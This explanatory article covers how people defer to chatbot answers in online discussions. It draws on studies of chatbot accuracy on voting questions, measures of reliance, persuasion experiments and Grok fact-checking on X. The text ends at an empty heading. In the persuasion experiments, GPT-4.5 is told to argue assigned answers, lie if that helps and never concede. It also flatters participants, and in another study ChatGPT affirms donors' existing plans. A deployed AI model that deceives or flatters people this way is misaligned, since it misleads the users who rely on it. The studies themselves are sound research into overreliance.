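# When people defer to chatbot answers in public discussion, and what communities do about it

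## What it means to defer to a chatbot in a discussion

Deferring to a source means adopting a claim because the source gave it, without checking the reasons oneself. People have long deferred to encyclopedias, doctors and well-read friends, and many now defer to chatbots. A language model is a program, trained on text, that writes answers to questions. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of June 2026 in which about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. About four in ten adults used them to search for information.

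Suppose two members of a town's online forum disagree about the last day to register to vote. A third member writes "I asked the chatbot and it said October 20" and pastes two paragraphs from it. The others may accept the date, or they may start arguing about whether the reply belonged in the thread. In December 2025, a user named embedding-shape asked in *Ask HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, whether the site should forbid such replies. One commenter, flkiwi, compared them to pasting the top result of a web search, but added that "people behave as if they believe AI results are authoritative". Another replied that unchecked search results cause the same trouble. That is partly right, but a search result at least comes with a publisher's name and an address that others can open. The pasted paragraphs may have neither, and the member who posted them may not know whether the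 date is right.

### Calling, pasting and restating

A chatbot's answer can get into a thread in three ways, and they differ mostly in what other readers get to see.

A participant can call a bot into the thread, as users of X do when they tag Grok, the chatbot built into that site. Everyone then sees the answer and the exact wording of the question, so they can see whether the question was loaded. But no participant has posted the answer under their own name.

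A participant can also paste the chatbot's answer. Readers see the text that person chose to post, but usually not the prompt, the name of the model or any earlier conversation that may have influenced the answer. This makes the answer harder to check, because someone else who asks the same question may get a different response. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on researchers who are studying this variation. They thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias, though one of them, Adam Berinsky, warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

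The third way to defer is to restate the chatbot's answer as one's own view. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on the Python programming language's forum, one contributor described a poster who had paraphrased chatbot material without attribution to hide its origin. People may also do this by accident, if they remember an answer but forget that it came from a chatbot. Either way, readers cannot take the source into account. If five members restate the same chatbot's answer, readers may also count it as five independent opinions, although all five come from one source and could repeat the same mistake.

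Some cases are mixed. One commenter under embedding-shape's post asked about a reply that presents the writer's own main idea and cites a chatbot only to support a detail. The writer defers to the chatbot on that detail, but most people would probably not call it deference on the main point.

These forms differ in who answers for the claim. Testimony is a statement offered as true by someone who can be questioned about it and held to it. The member who restates the chatbot's date gives testimony, but it is weak because they have no good answer to a follow-up question such as "where did you see that?" When a member pastes the chatbot's reply, it is unclear whether they are vouching that registration closes on October 20 or only that a chatbot produced that date. People on forums such as LessWrong dispute whether generated text can be testimony at all.

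### Why a well-written answer can be wrong

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Training sets the numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts text people have written, and later so that its answers score well with human raters or automatic checks.

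If a chatbot's training text contains the previous election's registration deadline many times and this year's not at all, the chatbot will probably complete the sentence "The last day to register is October" with the old date. The result will be as grammatical and sound as confident as it would with the correct date.

Many chatbots now search the web before answering instead of relying only on their training, and some draw on maintained databases. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one such database link, live in the United States by October 20, which gives ChatGPT registration rules and deadlines from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. This should help with the question in the thread above. It also allows new errors, since a chatbot can retrieve an outdated page or misreport an accurate one, and the answer will read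 just as smoothly.

When a person writes clearly about a subject such as voter registration and uses the right terms, they have usually dealt with it before. A language model writes well about nearly everything, so its fluency is not evidence that it knows the subject, but readers still treat it as evidence. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people put more trust in fluent, well-structured answers, regardless of accuracy. References raised trust too, even fabricated ones, until people looked them up. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they did not know the source. One possible explanation given in the paper is that they mistook complex wording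 for quality. This remains a guess because the experiment, for the sake of realism, did not match the two kinds of advice in wording or length.

### How reliable chatbots are in late 2026

Chatbots are more reliable on some subjects than others, which makes it harder to decide when to defer to them. By late 2026, language models were proving famous mathematical conjectures, yet chatbots still made mistakes on the much simpler subject of how and when to vote.

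The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI products answer American voters: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and entered them word for word. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no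 answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

The companies objected to parts of this. In an NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replied that part of the test had used its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Even if Claude's figure is somewhat too high for ordinary users, results vary enough between products that "the chatbot said so" means little unless you know which chatbot.

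When a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, a computer can reject a faulty step, so a model can try again until every step passes. There is no comparable check for an outdated voter registration deadline. The rule is local and may change between elections, and the page from the last election is often still online.

Other tests from 2026 produced quite different figures. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time and did better than search engines. These figures do not contradict each other,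 since the tests used different questions and marking standards, but they do not provide a single accuracy rate that would apply to the next pasted answer.

### Trust, reliance and the weight on advice

Reliance is how far a person's final answer follows the advice they received. Trust is an attitude people report, and it doesn't always match their reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and warned against using trust ratings to judge whether people rely on a system appropriately. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with an adviser before deciding on a donation. They rated language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but their final donations did not differ by whether they had talked to a model, a person or nobody.

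People can err through overreliance, which means following wrong advice when their own answer was right, or underreliance, which means rejecting right advice when their own answer was wrong. To count either error, a researcher has to record the first answer, the advice and the final answer, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance more loosely, as accepting any incorrect advice. The narrower definition counts only cases where the advice led someone to abandon a right answer. It excludes people who would have been wrong anyway, because accepting the advice left them no worse off.

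Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a source and how often that source is right. (Model calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence.) People do adjust their trust, but not always according to how often the source is right. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. One participant relied on ChatGPT heavily for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions, especially in unfamiliar fields. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it bases trust on how much harm an error would do rather than how likely the error is, and a chatbot may be more accurate on a high-stakes question than on a trivial one.

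When the answer is a number, psychologists measure reliance as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants, a chatbot gives 600,000, and the person settles on 480,000. They have moved 80,000 of the 200,000 between their guess and the chatbot's figure, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if they had ignored the chatbot and 1 if they had adopted its figure.

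People usually give a human adviser's advice a weight below one half. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Only the description predicted the weight once the analysis accounted for the other factors; participants' age and gender made no difference. AI advice seems to fall in the same range. In the forecasting tasks of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.38 for one AI adviser, 0.41 for another and 0.44 for a human expert.

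In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, with an AI's recommendation to help. Those who believed the AI was ten percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more weight, and those who were ten points more confident in their own judgement gave it about 0.03 less. Good calibration would require adjustments in these directions, but the effects are small, and people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy may be wrong.

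An average weight can also misrepresent how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it whole the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In their experiment, though, where 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours, averaging was the most common behaviour. Disputes in a thread often leave no room for averaging, because a question such as whether a bill passed has only two possible answers.

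### A hundred questions with two answers

For questions like that, counting right answers is simpler. On 100 questions with two options each, a person working alone might get 60 right and a chatbot 80. If they disagree on 40 questions, the chatbot is right on 30 of those and the person on 10, because with only two options one of them must be right whenever they disagree.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
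| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 50 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 30 | 10 |

In an example with 100 questions, a person and a chatbot are both right on 50, only the chatbot is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Following the chatbot changes the person's score only on the 40 questions where one of them is right and the other is wrong. A person who never follows it gets 60 right, and one who always follows it gets 80. Someone who follows it on a random 70% of those 40 questions gets 74 on average, made up of the 50 both got right, 21 of the chatbot's 30 and 3 of their own 10. Someone who follows it only when it is right gets 90, which is the maximum because both are wrong on the other 10.

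Trust calibration could raise the number of correct answers from 80 to at most 90. Reaching 90 would require knowing every time the chatbot is wrong, but partial knowledge also helps. Suppose 12 of the 40 disagreements concern local rules, where the chatbot is right on only 4, and the other 28 concern general facts, where it is right on 26. A person who knows only that the chatbot is weak on local rules can keep their own answer on those 12 and follow the chatbot on the rest. That gives 50 + 8 + 26, or 84 correct answers.

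The person who scored 74 is harder to diagnose. In 40 disagreements with the chatbot, that person accepted 7 wrong answers and rejected 9 right ones, showing both overreliance and underreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that counting these mistakes confuses how often a person follows the AI with how well the person chooses when to follow it. The paper defines the level of reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person, which here is 0.7. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker at the same level, who in this example would follow the chatbot 28 times, always when it is right, and score 88. Of the 16 answers lost between 90 and 74, 2 come from following the chatbot too seldom and 14 from following it on the wrong occasions, which the paper calls discrimination loss.

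General warnings about AI can therefore make some people less accurate. A person who cannot tell good answers from bad ones scores 60 + 20*p*, where *p* is the share of disagreements in which they follow the chatbot. If a warning lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.5 and does nothing else, the score falls from 74 to 70. That person would score highest by following the chatbot every time. The result reverses if the chatbot is right less often than the other person when they disagree, as may well be the case when the other person has the election office's page open.

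The early evidence on how much of the gap people close in practice is not very encouraging. Guo and colleagues note that in many studies people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants questioned a language model before judging which of two answers was correct. They moved toward the model's guess less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could tell right guesses from wrong ones to some extent. But there was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone.

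All of these measures assume that the person had an answer before seeing the advice, but many readers of a thread don't have one. Someone who doesn't know the registration deadline and finds a chatbot's date already posted has no date of their own to compare it with, so they never have to wonder which of two dates is right.

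## Experiments with right and wrong AI advisers

A reader who cannot judge whether a chatbot's date is correct can still consider how often the chatbot has been right before. Studying whether people do this is hard with ordinary chatbots, because researchers cannot control when the chatbots are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled this by telling a language model which answer to argue for. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses and analyses before each one.

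### Five conversations with an adviser

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. Intuition often gives the wrong answer to such questions. In one, a canoe carrying a rock floats in a swimming pool, and participants had to say whether the pool's level rises or falls when someone moves the rock into the water. (It falls.) Students got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

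They then discussed five of the questions in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered each again afterwards. In Experiment 1 the adviser was GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Its instructions were to persuade the participant of an assigned answer, to lie if that helped, and never to change sides. The participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

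In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. These conversations covered questions the participant had felt sure about, two answered correctly and two wrongly. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer to a question they had felt unsure about. This made the adviser right for about half the participants regardless of its earlier record, so the groups differed mainly in that record.

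The researchers counted how many people ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question. Some would have switched without any persuasion, simply because they were unsure, so the researchers compared the result with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) / 2

Here *c* is the person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. Under this formula, someone who is certain never switches by chance, while someone with no idea switches half the time. A student who was 20% confident about the canoe would have a baseline of (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 40%, which was also the average in Experiment 1. This baseline is probably too high, since a person who has just picked an answer to a hard question may well pick it again.

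### With and without feedback

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the final question, 95% of those whose adviser had been right all four times before sided with it, compared with 80% of those whose adviser had been right twice and 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Only the gap between 95% and 61% was statistically significant. The students learned from the adviser's record, but not very much. Most of those whose adviser had always been wrong still followed it, even though they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of only 2.5 out of 7.

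True claims had no significant advantage on the final question, where the adviser succeeded 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Among students whose adviser had a perfect record, 96% of those who started with the right answer gave it up, which is overreliance in the narrow sense. Overall, accuracy on that question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, while average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

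Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students and no feedback. This time the adviser's record made no difference. The adviser succeeded with 90% of students when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time and 89% when it had always been wrong. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust in a good adviser.

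The experiment's design made it hard for students to judge their advisers. People can normally check whether an adviser agrees with them on things they know, but here every adviser agreed with the student on two of the four early questions and disagreed on two. The always-right adviser agreed with the student's correct answers and the always-wrong adviser agreed with the incorrect ones, so a student who felt sure of all four answers could not tell the difference. Even answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. The results therefore don't show that students ignored obvious warning signs. People are presumably right more often about the things they feel sure of in daily life, so they may be better at spotting a bad adviser there.

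The students did judge the arguments for themselves to some extent. When the adviser disagreed with them on the early questions in Experiment 2, they deferred to it 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. But their greater resistance to the always-wrong adviser did not carry over to the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to decide that the adviser was unreliable.

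### Talking people out of right answers

Low confidence made persuasion easy in the first two experiments. Experiment 3 was a harder test for the adviser because the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence was 95%, and the chance baseline was about 3%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every student it persuaded had over-relied on it.

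The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have an adviser that was always right or always wrong. Half of the groups had conversations, as before. The others saw only a one-line hint in which "the LLM Assistant" named an answer without giving a reason.

The table shows how often people ended up with the adviser's answer on the final question in all four experiments. The last three columns give the adviser's record in the first four conversations.

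| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, GPT-4.5 conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, hint only | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
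| 4, GPT-5 conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

According to the paper's abstract, people trusted helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%, and without feedback, an unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and a helpful one 38%. All four figures come from the conversations in Experiment 3 and measure how often students abandoned a correct answer they were very sure of, not how often people trust models in general. The difference between 48% and 38% was not significant, so it does not show that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive. Each group had only 39 to 61 students.

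Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, and hints persuaded 17%. On the main measure, the adviser's record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. This suggests that the students were mostly learning how often a source was right, and that rapport from chatting added little. The hint is the closest thing in these experiments to a forum reply consisting only of "the chatbot says October 20". When students got no feedback, a hint led about one in six to drop a right answer they had been almost certain of.

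### AI advisers and human advisers

In Experiment 4, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others talked to another participant. Both kinds of adviser were given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The researchers recruited American adults online instead of students, gave everyone feedback, and used only advisers that had been right either every time or half the time.

The abstract's comparison of 83% for AI advisers with 65% for human ones comes from this experiment and covers all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the answer the person already had. In first conversations where the adviser and the person disagreed, the AI succeeded 83% of the time and the human 50%. A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right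 half the time. The corresponding figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, which were not significantly different.

The abstract describes this as greater trust in AI advisers, but participants were not told in advance which kind they had. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 worked out that it was an AI. Those who talked to a person could not tell, and they were about equally easy to persuade whether they thought the adviser was a human or an AI. GPT-5's advantage probably came from what it wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones. When defending a right answer, it made a false statement in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the human advisers, one of whom claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The human advisers were not experts, and they often had to argue against their own answer. So GPT-5 was better at arguing about science puzzles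 than a random person recruited online, and a physics teacher might have done much better.

True claims did have an advantage in Experiment 4, mainly for the human advisers, who succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Jones and colleagues pooled the AI conversations from all four experiments and found that the advantage was larger when people started out more confident. It was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. People tend to consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, where true claims had little advantage. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, although people who liked effortful thinking were slightly harder.

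Research on computer advice from before chatbots produced conflicting results. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, which they called "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Experiment 4 found some evidence of both. People relied less on GPT-5 after seeing it make mistakes, but even when it had been wrong half the time, they relied on it about as much as on a human who had always been right.

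### How far the results carry over

Several features of these experiments probably made people easier to persuade than they would be in a forum thread. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and were not supposed to look anything up, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted doing so. In the thread about voter registration, anyone can open the election office's page. The experiments measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they do not show whether the effect lasted.

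The instruction to persuade is harder to assess. Ordinary chatbots make mistakes, but they do not usually defend a wrong answer by any means available, and an adviser that is wrong four times in a row is much worse than the products people use. On the other hand, Jones and colleagues note that a model might be more persuasive when its error is accidental. GPT-4.5 sometimes dropped its assigned answer and gave the correct one, most often on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the false answer is hard to defend.

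The results remain largely relevant after GPT-4.5's retirement because people also followed GPT-5 most of the time. They did so even though GPT-5 flattered them far less, in 8% of comparable conversations against 40% for GPT-4.5, and never conceded in 702 conversations. However, the finding that people cannot calibrate their trust without feedback comes only from students at one American university using GPT-4.5, because everyone in Experiment 4 got feedback.

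Relying heavily on a chatbot at first can be sensible when it is right more often than the person asking. But in these experiments, people without feedback did not cut back when the adviser deserved less trust. The feedback in the experiments was also immediate and beyond dispute, whereas a correction in a thread is usually another member's post, which readers must also decide whether to believe. Jones and colleagues leave open whether people can learn from such weaker signals.

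### Advice about money and morals

Many arguments are about what someone should do, and in those an adviser's record is harder to define. In the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, for example, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They trusted ChatGPT more than human advisers (5.6 against 4.4 out of 7), but their donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

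The advisers in the two studies had different roles, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, who found that AI advisers changed people's answers very often. In the donation experiment, the researchers did not tell ChatGPT to push for a particular amount. When it suggested one, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the person was already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. Donations might have changed if it had argued for that in the chats. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people would do if a trusted adviser firmly disagreed with them.

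The evidence is thinner outside the laboratory. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These are people's own accounts, and some of the people may have already been planning to do what the AI advised.

Moral advice from a chatbot can change opinions even when it comes without reasons. *Justification optional*, a paper that began circulating in 2025, reports an experiment in which 1,269 people faced a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save others and saw advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. They accepted advice as readily without an argument as with one, whichever source it was attributed to. The paper suggests that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

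Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary problems, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. In one of their studies, 490 people first tried out an AI adviser that gave either sensible or useless answers. The useless one recommended daily interpretive dance to a person who asked about teammates not doing their share. People rated the useless adviser far lower, but when it later gave a reasonable-sounding opinion on a dilemma, it swayed them about as much as the same text from the sensible adviser. The students who rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 had also followed its advice.

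A further study gave 663 people a recommendation to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop to the higher bidder, and varied the reasons for it. A recommendation with no reasons, only a restatement of the problem, moved opinions about 7 points towards that option on a 100-point scale, and adding good reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply, moved opinions about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it without weighing the reasons for themselves.

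People may also defer more readily when a chatbot recommends what they already wanted to do. In the study with the useless adviser, selfish advice changed answers more than altruistic advice did. Similarly, participants in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) followed AI advice that encouraged dishonesty, even when told that an algorithm had written it, but did not follow AI advice that encouraged honesty.

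Giving reasons for the AI's recommendation also made no detectable difference in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), where 400 people had that recommendation when choosing a pension portfolio. This is hard to reconcile with Experiment 3, where a conversation persuaded far more people than a bare answer. The results may differ because a chatbot in conversation can respond to each person's objections, while a written justification is the same for everyone. If so, a chatbot answer pasted into a thread may influence readers less than the chatbot influenced the member who pasted it.

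## Asking Grok to check facts on X

A user of X who doubts a post can reply to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok's account posts a public answer. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and X has let people tag it in threads for free since March 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) note in *Fact-check?* that only paying subscribers now get replies at busy times. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar bot on X.

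*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check facts between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A revised version from September 2026 puts the count at 1,555,275. Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

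### Who asks and who reads the answer

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, randomly sampled Grok's replies from its first three months in X's threads, matched each with the message that prompted it, and used a language model to sort the 169,137 pairs by the purpose of the prompt. Requests to verify something made up 17.8%, and general requests for information 36.6%. The verification share is more than twice the 7.6% above, probably because the two teams defined a fact-check differently and Bobek and colleagues included every language. More than half of their prompts were not in English.

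In this sample, 76.8% of users appear only once. Bobek and colleagues conclude that many people try Grok but few use it intensively. However, the figure is also compatible with a good deal of repeated use, because the sample contains only a small part of Grok's replies. Renault and colleagues' figures imply about 22 million interactions with the two bots in roughly seven months, so the sample's 169,137 pairs may be around 2% of the total for three months. At that rate, about nine in ten of the people in the sample who had asked ten times would appear just once.

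There is stronger evidence that most of Grok's replies reach few people. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. The person who asked is usually the main reader, although an answer under a viral post can reach many more people.

X also has Community Notes, a slower system in which users write notes about posts and X uses other users' ratings to choose which notes to display. Bobek and colleagues found that a typical verification request came about six hours after the post, and Grok usually answered within three minutes. By early 2026, Wack and Warren found a median response time of 59 seconds. In Bobek and colleagues' study, when a post eventually got a visible note, the note typically appeared 21 hours after the post, and in 85.7% of these cases someone had already called Grok. Wack and Warren collected verification requests from January and February 2026 and found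 a visible note on only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that people had asked about.

X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so readers also can't use notes to confirm that a post is true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes defending the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. In a database covering 39 organisations, 8% of verdicts were "true". Grok answers whatever people ask, and 51.4% of its clear verdicts on posts were "true". Grok may therefore be the only fact-checker that will confirm an accurate post for someone who doubts it, which is an advantage if its verdicts are right.

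### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of the posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one was wrong. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third.

The researchers also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The bots' rates are better judged against that 64.0% than against 100%. No bot could agree with every fact-checker, because they differ among themselves over, for example, how to rate a claim that is accurate but misleading.

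A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose there are only two possible ratings and each fact-checker is right 76% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

A bot that never made a mistake would agree with each of these fact-checkers only 76% of the time. The real ratings had more than two options, so these numbers don't apply directly. But a bot as good as a typical fact-checker should score about 64%, and both bots scored lower.

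A sample of 100 posts is too small to measure the size of the difference precisely. If each post supplied one independent comparison, the margin of error around Grok's 54.5% would be about 10 percentage points either way. The gap between the bots and the humans was still statistically significant, presumably because several people rated each post, which made the comparison more precise. The sample is far too small for narrower questions. If 20 of the posts were about wars, the margin of error for Grok's performance on wars would be about 22 points.

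The result changed in the September 2026 revision, which has a new title and two more authors. As Wack and Warren report it, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with them 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap between those two rates shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, and more than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. The revision may also have tested a different version of Grok. In the earlier paper, the versions that xAI offers to developers did about as well as the human fact-checkers, while the bot on X did worse.

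Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the first version of Renault and colleagues' paper found that the bots called 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading true. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of 600 of their cases, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These figures leave out the cases in which Grok gave a mixed verdict or Perplexity could not decide, where disagreement is most likely. The two models can also agree on a wrong verdict, because they search the same web.

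Readers could check more of Grok's answers themselves if it cited its sources. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of its answers linked to or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

### Deference, mockery and debate

A person who asks Grok about a post hasn't yet deferred to it, and neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren could observe whether people accepted the answers. Many don't seem to be asking in earnest. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the sincerity of each request, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok under a post just to mock its author. In Bobek and colleagues' study, the humour category made up 9.9% of prompts of all kinds.

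Another 12.5% of their prompts were in a category called debate, in which users challenged a view or looked for supporting arguments. Debate was more common among people who appeared in the sample more than once (18.6%) than among those who appeared once (10.3%). Some users argue with the bot itself. In July 2026, a conservative commentator demanded that Grok agree that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen. Raw Story's *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026) reports that he lost the argument.

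Tagging Grok may also be a safer way to contradict someone. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 that went through Grok, on subjects such as vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections had received a personal attack, compared with none of those who used Grok. Caramancion suggests that people attack less when the correction seems to come from a machine.

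That may be right, but the comparison is not a fair test. The Grok group included replies that only asked whether a claim was true, which give an opponent less to be angry about than a contradiction. The study also only included corrections that had at least one reply, and Grok's own answer may have counted as that reply. Some corrections in the Grok group may therefore have escaped attack because hardly anyone read them.

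Someone may tag Grok to win an argument without trusting it themselves, but the tactic works only if other readers trust it or the opponent thinks they will.

### Do people believe the verdicts?

Renault and colleagues tested fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Naming Perplexity did not have this effect. Grok's name is always visible on X, so its answers probably divide readers there too. Pasting the same text elsewhere without naming Grok would avoid this, but it would hide a source that readers evidently care about.

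An earlier experiment had a worse result. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones.

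ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 of them false and was unsure about the other 13. Its fact-checks did not improve people's discernment between true and false headlines, whereas human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people took "I don't know" to mean the story might be true.

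ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and Grok confirms claims far more often than it did. But the harm from doubting true headlines is still relevant to X. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts people ask about are accurate. When Grok wrongly rejects one of these, it confirms a doubt the person already had.

### Contradictory answers about one video

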